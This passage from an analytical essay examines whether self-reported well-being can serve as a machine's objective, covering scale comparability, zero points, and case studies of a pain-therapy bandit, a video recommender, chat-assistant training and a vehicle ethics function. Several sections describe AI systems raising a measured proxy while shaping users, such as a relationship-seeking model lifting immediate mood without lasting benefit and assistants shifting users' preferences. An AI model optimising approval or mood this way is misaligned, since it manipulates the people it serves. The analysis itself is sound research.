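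Individual mood averages in the dialysis study had a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a recalibration of that size, 0.30 standard deviations, would shift them by 0.15 points. If the whole shift made the patients look happier than they were, their true mood would be 0.55 and the gap between them and healthy people would be 0.28, about twice the recorded gap. The healthy people's guess of −0.38 would still be far too low. Recalibration of the usual size could therefore hide a moderate loss, but it couldn't make a life as bad as outsiders imagine look like the one that patients report.

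### What depends on the explanation

Suppose a robot's owner rated his life at 7 before he fell ill, and rates it at 7 again three years into the illness. If he has adapted, the second rating is accurate because his days feel as good as they used to, and a Benthamite robot is right to spend its time on something else. If he has recalibrated, he now calls 7 what he would once have called 5, and the robot is overlooking a man who feels worse than he did before the illness.

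Suppose a cure becomes available. If he has really adapted, it might bring him a few happy weeks and then leave his mood where it was, although he might want it for other reasons, such as living longer or being able to travel. If he has only recalibrated, the cure would make every day better, but his standards may rise again once he is well, so he could still answer 7. A robot that maximised the score would have little reason to arrange the cure in either case, and in the second case that would be a serious mistake.

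Brazier and colleagues mention the argument that response shift should not be a concern, because it reflects how patients adapt and cope. That argument works for someone who has found new things to enjoy, but not for someone who has merely stopped expecting to feel good.

### Being wrong about a present feeling

All these methods assume that people can at least tell how they feel now. According to an old argument, they cannot fail to. If a pain is nothing more than how it feels, it seems that it cannot feel different from how it is.

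The philosophers Daniel Haybron and Eric Schwitzgebel think that people can misjudge their own feelings, because having a feeling is different from forming a judgement about it. Haybron compares some moods to the hum of a refrigerator, which people may notice only when it stops. Someone can be anxious for months without noticing and sincerely say that they are fine. Schwitzgebel describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He looks inward and denies it, but he suspects that she can read his face better than he can read his own mind. A defender of the old argument can say that an unnoticed mood is not really felt and so does not count as experience, but that is hard to believe about the anxious person, who usually recognises how unpleasant the anxiety was once it lifts.

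Researchers can accept all this and still measure well-being, because they do not need every answer to be right. They can think of an answer as

answer = feeling + constant error + random error

Averaging more answers reduces random error. With a typical error of 1.3 points, the average of a hundred independent answers is off by only about 0.13. A constant error remains in the average but cancels out in comparisons, as a misplaced zero point usually does. If everybody overlooks half a point of background tension, measured happiness will be too high, but the difference between two groups or two years will be correct. Haybron accordingly doubts claims such as "most people are happy" more than claims that one group is happier than another.

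The reply fails when the error differs between the things being compared. A robot that takes a hundred readings from an owner with unnoticed anxiety will get the same wrong answer each time, and if treatment makes him more aware of his feelings, his score may fall as he gets better. Errors can also differ between groups. When the volunteers in the dialysis study looked back on their week, the patients remembered their moods correctly, but the healthy people remembered theirs as worse than they had been. The patients therefore remembered being happier than the healthy people did, although the patients' recorded moods had been, if anything, slightly lower.

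## Whether answers can be compared and added across people

A robot that serves two people has to weigh one person's answers against the other's. Suppose it can spend the week either raising Anna's rating of her life from 3 to 5 or raising Ben's from 7 to 10. Adding the scores favours Ben, by three points to two. But the sum is meaningful only if a point represents as much well-being near the bottom of the scale as near the top, and as much for Anna as for Ben. The third premise of the argument for reported well-being requires both assumptions.

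The economists who doubted that anyone could measure another person's feelings also gave up on comparing feelings between people. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists' interest in self-reported feelings returned only in the 1970s. Researchers now routinely average people's answers, so the old doubt has become a practical question about how much those averages depend on untested assumptions.

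### What sums, averages and lengths of life require

Some numerical scales carry more information than others. Finishing places in a race give only an order. Degrees Celsius also give meaningful differences, but 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C, because the zero is arbitrary. Lengths have a true zero, so one plank can be twice as long as another.

| Scale | What it fixes | Changes that lose nothing | What it supports |
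|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Order | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Medians, "better than" |
| Interval | Order and differences | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Averages, and sums over a fixed set of people and a fixed time |
| Ratio | Order, differences and zero | Multiplying by a positive number | Trade-offs between how good a life is and how long it lasts |

Each row describes a single scale. Adding answers across people also requires their scales to share a unit, and comparing the levels of two different groups requires a shared starting point as well.

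Suppose two groups of two people answer on a scale from 1 to 10. In group A both answer 6, and in group B one answers 3 and the other 10. Everybody uses the scale in the same way, but true well-being is the logarithm of the answer, so each further point adds less than the one before.

| | Answers | Mean answer | Mean of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6, 6 | 6 | 1.79 |
| Group B | 3, 10 | 6.5 | 1.70 |

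Group B is ahead on the raw answers but behind on true well-being. The logarithm keeps the answers in the same order, so if they are only ordinal, there is no reason to prefer either column.

A machine could avoid the problem by maximising the median, which depends only on the order of the answers. But if three people answer 2, 7 and 9, the median stays at 7 when the first person's answer falls to 1, so this objective would give the machine no reason to help that person.

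### The result of Bond and Lang

The two-group example has a general form, which Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, set out for surveys with a few ordered answers. Take the American question that offers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". People who tick the same box can differ in how happy they are, and the top and bottom boxes have no outer limit. Without further assumptions, group A certainly has the higher average only if three conditions hold:

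1. Nobody in A ticks the bottom box.
2. Nobody in B ticks the top box.
3. The share of A in the top box is at least as large as the share of B in the middle one.

If even one person in group B answers "very happy", that person might be so happy that B's average exceeds A's. Real surveys almost never meet the conditions for ranking two groups by average happiness. In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) checked the World Values Survey and found only one country, Malaysia, where none of the 1,300 respondents chose the lowest answer. In every other country, at least one person chose each answer, so Bond and Lang couldn't rank any two countries.

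Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. That settles the ranking only if the curves are equally wide. Otherwise, one can stretch the top of the scale by replacing each happiness level h with e<sup>ch</sup>, where a larger c stretches it more. A group with mean μ and variance σ² then has the average

exp(cμ + ½c²σ²)

The variance has entered the average, so the more spread-out group gains from stretching. Let A have mean 0.6 and variance 1, and B mean 0.5 and variance 1.2. The two draw level at

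c = 2(μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / (σ<sub>B</sub>² − σ<sub>A</sub>²) = 0.2 / 0.2 = 1

and B leads for any larger c. When the group with the higher mean is also the more spread out, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the order instead.

Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known findings and could reverse all of them. Nigeria ranks fifth of 59 countries if happiness follows a bell curve in each. It ranks first if happiness is as lopsided as American wealth, with a few people far above the rest, and last if it is equally lopsided the other way, with a few people far below the rest. Their analysis of 14 European countries is closer to a machine's task because it concerns a trade-off. Under bell curves, one percentage point of unemployment lowers happiness as much as 1.73 points of inflation. Stretching the top of the happiness scale modestly reduces this to 1.00, and stretching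 it further makes unemployment appear to raise happiness.

These reversals may not all be measurement errors. Bond and Lang point out that stretching the bottom of the scale has the same effect as giving more weight to the least happy people. A planner could give them that extra weight on moral grounds while accepting every answer at face value.

### How unevenly people space the scale

A relabelling of the scale that reverses a result may still be implausible. In *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) replied that most reversals require people to use the scale very non-linearly, while the evidence suggests they use it roughly linearly. In German data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables.

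To test whether a reversal is possible, they compare how many people in each group are at or below each point on the scale. If the same group has more every time, no relabelling can change the order. In the two-group example, B has more people at or below 3, 4 and 5 (one against none), while A has more at or below 6, 7, 8 and 9 (two against one), so the order can change.

How easily it changes is a further question, which Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, made measurable. They compare the gaps between neighbouring answers:

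C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest standard deviation possible)

C is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. For the logarithm on a scale from 1 to 10, C is about 0.25. In a survey, 1,127 British and American adults rated their lives and then moved sliders from random starting positions along a line to show how far apart the answers had been in their minds. About 36% of those who passed the checks said they had meant the steps to be equal, and the average C was 0.17. Several other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their height in centimetres, gave average values of C between 0.12 and 0.24.

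By this standard the logarithm is somewhat more extreme than typical use. Yet A ties with B at a C of only 0.045, far below the average, because B led by only half a point. Whether uneven steps matter depends heavily on how close the options are.

The same pattern appears in published research. Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60% of the estimates would change sign under some relabelling of the scale, and about 25% would do so under a relabelling no more uneven than people's average use of it. But within that limit, almost none of the statistically significant results that the papers discuss would reverse. Kaiser and Lepinteur also addressed the other half of Bond and Lang's argument, which concerns differences among people who tick the same box. When respondents rated their lives both in whole numbers and on a continuous line,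 the two sets of answers gave nearly identical results.

Estimates of trade-offs are much less robust to relabelling than the signs of effects. In Gallup data on 1.2 million Americans, becoming unemployed lowers people's rating of their lives under every possible relabelling. But how much income would make up for it depends on the size of the effect. For someone on the median income, it is about $226,000 a year if the steps on the scale are equal, and between $186,000 and $312,000 if C can be as high as 0.20.

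This is reassuring for researchers, who often want to know only whether something helps or harms. It is less reassuring for a machine, which has to choose between actions that each help somebody, because that choice depends on the size of each benefit.

Behaviour offers a check that doesn't depend on how people describe their own use of the scale. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) used about 700,000 observations over four decades and found that the likelihood of later leaving a job or a partner fell almost in a straight line as satisfaction rose. A single number for a person's feelings also predicted more than a whole set of economic and social variables did. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10% chance of quitting.

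Each step up the scale lowers the chance of leaving by about the same amount. This implies that each step stands for about the same amount of feeling only if the chance of leaving is itself a straight-line function of feeling. If the chance of leaving rises faster and faster as misery deepens, the steps would be uneven. Similarly, the sliders show only that people think of the numbers as evenly spaced, which they can do without being able to tell whether the feelings behind them are.

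### When two people use the scale differently

Everything so far assumes that people share one way of turning feelings into numbers. Bond and Lang tested this assumption wherever a survey offered at least four possible answers, and rejected it every time. Their test assumes that feelings follow a normal distribution or a simple transformation of one. It also doesn't measure how large the differences between people are, and in samples of many thousands it will detect differences too small to matter.

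To see which differences would mislead a machine, suppose that each person i answers in a straight line:

answer = a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> · well-being

The constant a<sub>i</sub> is the person's general tendency to answer high or low. Like a constant error, it drops out when a machine compares two actions that affect the same people, but the factor b<sub>i</sub> remains. If Anna uses the whole scale and Ben keeps between 4 and 6 for the same range of feeling, a machine that adds their scores will count any improvement in Anna's life five times as much as an equal improvement in Ben's, and so will mostly serve Anna.

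Calibration questions are an attempt to measure such differences. Researchers ask everybody to rate the same thing, often a vignette, which is a short description of an imaginary person's life. If two people give the same vignette different numbers, they are presumably using the scale differently. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, wrote five such lives. One person has a dull job that covers the essentials and wishes for closer ties with family, and the typical respondent gave this life a 6. Another has a good job and sees friends fairly often, and typically got an 8. With these two as fixed points, one can convert anybody's rating of their own life:

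adjusted = 6 + 2 · (own life − duller life) / (better life − duller life)

Suppose a woman rates the two lives 7 and 9 and her own life 8, which gives her an adjusted score of 7. A man rates the same two lives 5 and 6 and his own life 6, which gives him an adjusted score of 8. Her raw score is two points higher than his, but her adjusted score is one point lower.

The method assumes that both respondents imagined the same life when they read the vignette, and that they judge their own lives by the standard they apply to strangers' lives. Cooper and colleagues tried to make the first assumption hold by telling respondents what each character cared about. The second assumption is doubtful for some of the people who matter most, such as patients, who may make allowances for their illness when they rate their own lives but rate a stranger's life more strictly.

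Corrections of this kind change results. In 2014 Viola Angelini and colleagues used vignettes with people over 50 in ten European countries and concluded that differences in how people use the scale account for much of the gap in life satisfaction between countries. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues put calibration questions to about 3,350 online workers in the United States in 2023. They found substantial differences in scale use, which were related to characteristics such as age and education. Adjusting for these differences changed some standard findings but not others. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite that work as evidence that a person's habits with scales carry over from one subject to another, which makes correction possible. Using their own sliders, they also found that education, ethnicity, age and other characteristics explained less than 6% of the variation in how unevenly people space the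 steps. Such idiosyncratic differences tend to cancel out in a survey of thousands, but not in a household of two.

Even perfect calibration with vignettes would show only that two people mean the same by "8" when they judge a stranger's life, not whether an evening of toothache is equally bad for both. The best evidence on that question comes from studies of pain. In the colonoscopy studies, physicians' ratings of how much each patient suffered correlated .67 with the patients' own, which Kahneman and colleagues take as a sign that people share a common scale. Such agreement would be hard to explain if each person used a private scale. However, physicians see winces and hear groans, so a stoical patient who hides the pain from the doctor may also play it down on the form, making both ratings too low.

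A designer could instead impose equality, for instance by rescaling everyone's answers to have the same spread. Nobody could then gain influence by using extreme numbers. But if Anna's answers vary more because her moods really vary more, rescaling would remove a difference that a Benthamite wants to count.

### Where zero lies

For comparisons that involve length of life, the zero point matters as much as the unit. The well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, multiplies each year of life by the person's life satisfaction during it, so a year at 7 counts as 7. This takes the bottom of the questionnaire as the point where life has no value. If that point really lies at z, the contribution of t years at satisfaction s is

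(s − z) · t

Suppose a machine can either give one person ten more years of life at a satisfaction of 4, or raise someone else from 6 to 8 for ten years.

| Zero point | Ten more years at 4 | Ten years at 8 instead of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | −10 | 20 |

The improvement is worth the same in every row, but the value of the extra years falls from twice that of the improvement to a negative number. If the zero point is set at 5, the machine would count the death of someone with a score of 4 as a gain.

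Maximising the average would not remove the danger. An average needs no zero, but it rises whenever someone below it dies.

The neutral point that Kahneman and colleagues describe is a principled candidate for zero, and they think it is distinctive enough to match one person's scale with another's. That works for ratings of a moment, where researchers can label the midpoint, but the usual life satisfaction question runs from "not at all" to "completely" satisfied and has no neutral label. Researchers have therefore asked people where on the scale they would place being dead. According to Cooper and colleagues, a 2018 study by Tessa Peasgood and colleagues put it at about 2 out of 10. In Cooper and colleagues' own experiment, however, participants were very reluctant to risk death even from a life rated 2.

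The two zeros can differ. A father may want to live through joyless years for the sake of his children, so the level at which he would rather be dead can be well below the level at which his days stop being pleasant. If we set the zero by his answers about death, we are relying on his preferences, and a Benthamite would object to that for the same reason as in health surveys.

### Utilities for levels of life satisfaction

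If the answers don't show how big the steps are, researchers can ask people what the steps are worth to them. Cooper and colleagues did this in April 2025 with 300 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex and party support. Participants considered gambles among the five imaginary lives and death. In half the main questions, they decided for themselves, as if choosing a medical treatment. In the others, they acted as policymakers who could give everyone the same life or make some people's lives better and others' worse, without knowing which group they would be in.

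The interviewing program offered each gamble first with a one in two chance of the worse result, then with one in five, one in ten and so on, down to one in a million, until the participant accepted. As in the standard gamble for health states, the point of indifference fixes the utility of the middle life m relative to the better life b and the worse life w. If p is the chance of the worse result at that point, the weight of the step down relative to the step up is

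λ = (U(m) − U(w)) / (U(b) − U(m)) = (1 − p) / p

A person who accepts a risk of up to one in two has a λ of 1, which means both steps count the same. When deciding for themselves, the typical participant refused a risk of one in two but accepted one in five, which gives a λ of about 2.2. When deciding for society, the typical participant also refused one in five but accepted one in ten, which gives a λ of about 6.1. Excluding the gambles involving death, 79% were averse to risk for themselves and 87% to inequality in society. Aversion to inequality had no detectable relation to people's politics.

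Such utilities can be used to calculate the level that, if everybody had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. With logarithmic utility, this level is 6 for group A and about 5.5 for group B, although B's average is 6.5. Cooper and colleagues did the same for the United Kingdom, where average life satisfaction was 7.45.

| Whose utilities | Equivalent level for the UK |
|---|---|
| Personal choices, mean curve | 6.99 |
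| Personal choices, median curve | 6.80 |
| Choices for society, mean curve | 6.53 |
| Choices for society, median curve | 5.69 |

The correction lowers the figure in all four rows, by between half a point and almost two points. Part of this reduction may be an artefact, because people tend to treat tiny probabilities as larger than they are. When Cooper and colleagues adjusted for this with typical figures from earlier research, the reductions shrank to between 0.30 and 0.74. The earlier figures come from probabilities of 1% and above, so applying them to one in a million is a guess.

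The results also don't show what the curves describe, because the gambles don't distinguish between three reasons for refusing. A participant may think that the fall from 6 to 4 feels worse than the rise from 6 to 8 feels good, may dislike risk, or may think it unfair to make one person better off by making another worse off. A Benthamite would want to correct the scores only for the first reason, since Benthamites count a given amount of pleasure the same whoever has it. Cooper and colleagues say that averaging life satisfaction amounts to taking Bentham's side, but that is true only if equal steps in the answers are equal steps in feeling.

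These utilities come from hypothetical choices, so they are decision utilities. The proposal was to give a machine people's experience instead of their choices, but this method uses choices to turn reports of satisfaction into something that can be added. A designer could avoid using choices by taking the plain sum of the reports, but that is also a rule, which assumes equal steps, equal units and a zero at the bottom of the form. The choice of rule changes the result for Anna and Ben, since the plain sum favours Ben by three points to two, while the logarithm favours Anna by 0.51 to 0.36. Cooper and colleagues expect their curves to be useful for aligning AI systems with human values, but they recommend that no system that needs the curves should operate without human supervision, and add that this may never change.

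## Machines already steered by what people report

Some machines already choose actions partly based on what people tell them. None of them maximises everybody's total well-being, so their designers could avoid most of the problems of comparing well-being between people. They still had to decide what to ask, how to turn the answer into a reward, and what the machine may change to get a better answer. Their choices differed widely across a telephone therapy programme, a video app, chat assistants and an automated vehicle that so far exists only as a formula.

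### Choosing a week's therapy from daily reports

Cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic pain teaches people to pace themselves, relax and stop expecting the worst. A full course takes about ten weekly sessions, and therapists are scarce. Some patients need far less, since up to a quarter of people in psychotherapy improve after one or two sessions. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes a planned trial among American veterans with back pain, in which a program would decide each week how much of a therapist's time each patient should get. The program would use reinforcement learning, which means it would try actions, receive a number called a reward after them, and gradually favour the actions that bring higher rewards.

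Every day, an automated telephone call asked patients to key in three things: the step count on their pedometer for the past 24 hours, how much they had practised their coping skills (from 0 to 10), and how much pain had interfered with their functioning. In the plan, only the first was the reward:

reward = number of steps reported

The other two answers described the patient's situation, so that the program could learn what worked for whom. Piette and colleagues chose steps because a pedometer counts them objectively and because the therapy aims to get people moving. They also noted that people's own estimates of their activity contain a lot of random error and tend to be too high. When they ran the trial, they also included pain-related interference in the reward.

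The program had three options for each week: a 45-minute call from a therapist, a 15-minute call, or an automated call with recorded feedback. It chose among them with an algorithm called LinUCB, which engineers had developed to pick news articles for readers. In its standard form, the algorithm gives each option a a score and takes the highest:

score(a) = θ<sub>a</sub> · x + α · √(xᵀ A<sub>a</sub>⁻¹ x)

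The list of numbers x describes the patient, and θ<sub>a</sub> contains the weights learned so far for option a, so the first term is the predicted reward. A<sub>a</sub> summarises the program's past trials of option a, so the second term, the uncertainty term, is large when the program has little experience of that option with similar patients. α scales this term. Suppose the program predicts 5,000 steps after a long call, with an uncertainty term of 200, and 4,900 after a short call, with an uncertainty term of 500. The scores are 5,200 and 5,400, so the program tries the short call and learns from the result.

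In a trial published in 2022, Piette and his colleagues randomly assigned 278 patients either to this programme or to the usual ten 45-minute telephone sessions. Pain-related disability improved at least about as much with the programme, which the trial plan had defined as a result no more than two points worse on a 24-item questionnaire. The programme used less than half the therapist time. After six months, twice as many of its patients as in the comparison group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability and pain intensity, according to Healio (2022). In the programme, 82% of patients completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% of the others (*AI Could Help Patients With Chronic Pain Avoid Opioids*, 2022).

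These are good results for the programme as a whole, but they don't show how much the learning contributed. The programme also gave patients daily calls and shorter sessions, which are easier to fit into a working week. A fixed timetable of one long call, a few short ones and some recordings might have done as well. Researchers would have to compare the algorithm with such a timetable to find out.

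### What kept the therapy trial safe

The program could do very little. If the first session is always a long one, as in the plan, three options in each of the nine remaining weeks allow 3⁹ = 19,683 different courses of therapy. But therapists and researchers had prepared the content of every session, so the program could not write a message, change a question or offer a patient anything new. LinUCB also picks only the option that looks best for the coming week, so it can't plan a sequence of weeks that would make patients easier to please later.

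A panel of experts could restrict the choices further. Piette and colleagues gave the example of a rule that would recommend two long sessions, whatever the algorithm selected, if a patient's activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row. The program would treat implausible jumps in the step count as missing. Missing reports kept the patient on the more intensive treatment, so an error would usually waste a therapist's time rather than deprive a patient of care.

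The researchers also measured outcomes separately from the reward. Assistants telephoned patients at three and six months to ask about disability, pain, mood, depression and quality of life. This separation was important because patients can walk more without feeling better. The therapy gave them a daily goal of the previous week's average plus 10%, which a determined patient could meet by walking despite the pain. The program would have counted that as a success, but the disability questionnaire might well have revealed the problem. However, the later surveys were also self-reports, so they could do little to identify patients who told everybody they were doing fine.

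### From steps to opioid misuse

The same research group then tried the method on opioid misuse, which people have more reason to hide. *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme for 228 patients who had come to an emergency department in pain and had recently misused opioid painkillers. For twelve weeks, patients received up to five short automated calls a week, and the system again chose among three kinds of session: a brief recorded message, a longer one, or a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor.

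Patients who had taken opioids answered three questions about the past 24 hours. Had they needed more than the prescribed amount to relieve their pain? Had they taken pills belonging to somebody else? Had they used the pills for other problems, such as poor sleep or sadness? "Several times" counted as 1, "once or twice" as 2 and "not at all" as 3. The program averaged each answer over the week and computed a risk score that it tried to lower:

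risk = 7 − [(need − 1) + (others' pills − 1) + (other problems − 1)]

A patient with weekly averages of 2.5, 3 and 2 has a risk of 7 − (1.5 + 2 + 1) = 2.5. Risk ranges from 1 (best) to 7 (worst). When the program predicted that a counsellor and a recording would work equally well, it chose the recording.

The program began by giving each option the same chance, and the share of contacts made by counsellors fell from 33.5% in the first five weeks to 16.4% after 125 weeks. Reported risk fell more steeply for later patients than for earlier ones, which Piette and colleagues take as evidence that the program had learned what worked. That is plausible, but this analysis left out patients who received usual care. The study ran from 2018 into the pandemic, so later patients may have differed from earlier ones in other ways.

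The reward measures behaviour and hardly reflects well-being. Patients who report taking no opioids during the week get the best score, even if they lie awake in pain without them. The program used pain reports to predict which session would work, but relieving pain did not in itself improve the score. The designers removed one incentive to lie by asking patients who reported no opioid use other questions instead, so that denying use did not shorten the call. The calls were burdensome enough that 46 of the 228 patients asked for fewer, and a machine that relied on frequent questions would probably draw the same complaint.

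### Predicting the answers of people nobody asked

Video apps have many more users and ask each of them much less. Their ranking models usually learn from behaviour, such as how long people watch and what they like or forward. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), Li, He and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese company Kuaishou, regard these signals as noisy proxies for satisfaction. Their system therefore also asks users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Users can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain" with one tap while the video plays.

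They justify the question with the theory of experienced utility, which they take to mean that asking people about their experience is an effective way to find out how they feel. The timing is right, since people answer while they are watching. But they are rating the video, whereas Kahneman and colleagues were interested in how pleasant a moment is. A viewer may be satisfied with a well-made report on a famine that leaves her miserable. She may also be satisfied with each of sixty videos and still wish she had spent the evening sleeping instead.

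The app shows the question on only about 0.5% of video views, because it interrupts people, and fewer than 2% of those who see it respond. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 answers. To use so few answers, engineers have to train a model that extends them to everyone else. Some earlier systems first guess the missing answers from people's behaviour and then treat the guesses as data. Li and colleagues instead add a separate branch to the ranking model, which learns only from the questionnaire. It gives each video a satisfaction score s and turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the user prefers video i to video j:

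P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

If the scores differ by 1, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until videos that people called satisfying tend to come out ahead of the others. The whole system then minimises a sum of three errors:

total error = behaviour error + λ₁ · questionnaire error + λ₂ · alignment error

The last term makes the main model rank satisfying videos higher, using the branch's estimates as a reference. The app uses the main model to choose what to show, and that model has learned from a great deal of behaviour and a few answers. The app therefore maximises a prediction of what people would watch and approve of, though most of them never answered.

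Li and colleagues compared this system with the existing one for seven days in two parts of the app, using 5.1% of its traffic.

| Change compared with the existing system | First part of the app | Second part of the app |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Time spent watching | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
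| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |

The gains are small. If they are relative changes, as is usual in such tests, a satisfaction rate of 60% would rise to about 60.6% in the first part. That may still be worth a lot of money to a company with hundreds of millions of users. Li and colleagues also interpret the extra time in the app as "sustained user value", which a one-week test can't establish. In the Facebook experiment, leaving the platform made people feel slightly better, which is a reason to doubt that more time in an app means more value to the user.

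To check that the answers are valid, Li and colleagues showed that people watch and like the videos they call satisfying more than other videos. This suggests that people don't answer at random. But the team introduced the questionnaire because they consider watching and liking unreliable guides to satisfaction, so agreement with those signals is weak evidence that the answers measure satisfaction any better.

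The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Some researchers correct for this by weighting each answer by one divided by the chance of receiving it. If regular users answer 2% of the time and occasional users 1%, their answers get weights of 50 and 100. The correction fails if the chance of answering depends on satisfaction, which seems likely here. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so someone who dislikes a long video and swipes away after three seconds never sees it.

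### Ratings now and well-being weeks later

Developers train chat assistants in a similar way, with replies in place of videos. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two replies and say which is better. A model learns to predict their verdicts, often with the same formula as above, and the assistant then learns to produce replies that the model scores highly. Developers ask the raters to judge the replies, not to report how they feel.

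Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think this works well when people can judge success immediately, as with code that either runs or doesn't, but less well for advice on a marriage or a career, where a welcome answer may be a bad one. They also explain how the credit-assignment problem keeps developers from simply training on later well-being. Suppose a user has thirty conversations in a month, each with twenty replies, and then rates her life once. That one rating has to cover all 600 replies and everything else that happened to her that month. Raters, by contrast, can judge a pair of replies in seconds.

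Small effects on well-being are also hard to detect. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial needs about 6,300 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points. A company with millions of users could run such a trial, but it would learn only which of two versions was better, weeks after releasing both.

*People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but It Does Not Improve Their Well-Being*, a 2025 study by Lennart Luettgau, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, gives its main result in its title. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked to an AI system for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. A system rewarded for people's willingness to act on its advice would have scored well without making them better off.

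The advice may still have been useful. Twenty minutes is a short time, and a good tip about a sore knee may help the knee without changing how someone rates their life as a whole. People also don't follow advice indiscriminately; *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which they rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. But advice backed by persuasive reasons can still turn out badly, so even a careful user's approval can't replace checking how the advice worked out.

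Longer studies show more clearly how results depend on when well-being is measured. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment with 20 sessions over a month. Researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and measured mood just before and after each conversation. People felt more positive after talking to the relationship-seeking version, by 2.53 percentage points (confidence interval 1.37 to 3.69). Its effect on mood then fell by 0.12 points per session, or about 2.3 points between the first session and the twentieth. The decline for the other version was a third as large and not statistically significant. Over the month, the relationship-seeking version did not improve people's psychological and social health.

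A machine that maximised mood after each conversation would select the relationship-seeking version, particularly if its designers tested it for only a few days. A machine that maximised well-being over the month would not favour that version, even though the two objectives differ only in when people report how they feel.

Conversations with a machine can also change the preferences people report. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences even when it is not* (August 2026) describes a study in which people had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. The daily conversations shifted these choices even among people who had not chosen emotional support. If a system can change whom people want to confide in, their later approval of it is partly a result of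 its influence on them.

The makers of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health, report better news. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), users' life satisfaction, relationships and sleep had improved after four weeks, and the study found no sign of growing isolation. But it had no control group, and people tend to look for help when they feel unusually bad. With a correlation of .6 between two answers from the same person, which is roughly what studies of life satisfaction find, people who join when they score 2 points below average will on average score

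2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8 points

higher the next time without any treatment. The makers acknowledge this problem. Still, they asked about life satisfaction after four weeks, which is closer to what matters than a rating of each reply, and random assignment would make the same question much more informative.

### A vehicle built from choices

The ethical goal function of Gros and colleagues comes from the same line of research as the proposal to make measured well-being a machine's goal, but it contains no reports of well-being. They fitted its weights to students' choices between traffic dilemmas, so the weights are the kind of decision utilities that Aliman and Kester had doubted. Gros and colleagues described the dilemmas in writing instead of using virtual reality because six attributes are hard to show at once in any other way. They acknowledge that more immersive presentations can change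 people's moral answers.

If one action would cause at most a minor injury and the other a severe injury or death, the function has the vehicle take the less harmful one. Otherwise, it adds up the fitted weights for each action and chooses the one with the higher total. The function puts severe injury and death in the same group, so no rule prevents the vehicle from trading one against the other.

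Suppose it can cross briefly into a bus lane and severely injure somebody, or stay in its lane and kill somebody, with everything else equal. In the model for serious cases, a severe injury has a weight of 0.45 and a death −0.70, while a minor traffic offence by the vehicle has −1.71 and a fully legal action 0. The totals are:

Bus lane, severe injury: 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26

Own lane, death: −0.70 + 0 = −0.70

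The vehicle would stay in its lane and kill the person. The model predicts that about 64% of people facing this choice would do the same, which is hard to believe. The weights are imprecise. For example, a minor offence carries a larger penalty than a moderate one such as speeding in a residential area (−1.24). The students may never have intended such a trade-off. A model can predict their choices fairly well and still contain combinations that most of them would reject if shown the result. Gros and colleagues say that the function needs testing against real behaviour or realistic simulations, and this example suggests also asking people directly about the choices it produces.

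Still, there is good reason to use choices here. Someone who dies in an accident can't report how it felt, and recording people's feelings wouldn't settle the moral question of who should bear a risk. The function does include experience, since psychological harm is one of its six attributes. But the weight on that harm reflects how much students minded a stranger's imagined trauma, whereas a Benthamite would want to know how bad the trauma is for the stranger.

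### How much each system can influence the answers

| | Pain therapy | Video app | Chat assistants | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people report | Steps and interference from pain | Satisfaction with a video | Which of two replies is better | Which of two actions is better |
| When | Daily, for ten weeks | During the video | Right after reading | Before the vehicle acts |
| What the machine can vary | Three types of session | Which videos each user sees | Every word of a reply | The vehicle's movements |
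| Influence on the people reporting | Limited | Considerable | Potentially very large | None at first |
| Check apart from the reward | Surveys at three and six months | A week of answers and app use | Separate trials lasting weeks | Predictions of choices held back from the fitting |

The vehicle is the least likely of these machines to influence its own respondents, because it learns nothing from them while it drives. That would slowly change if designers adopted the feedback loop that Gros and colleagues propose, in which society revises the function over time. People who had lived among such vehicles for years might come to accept what they were used to, and their new choices would then partly reflect the old weights.

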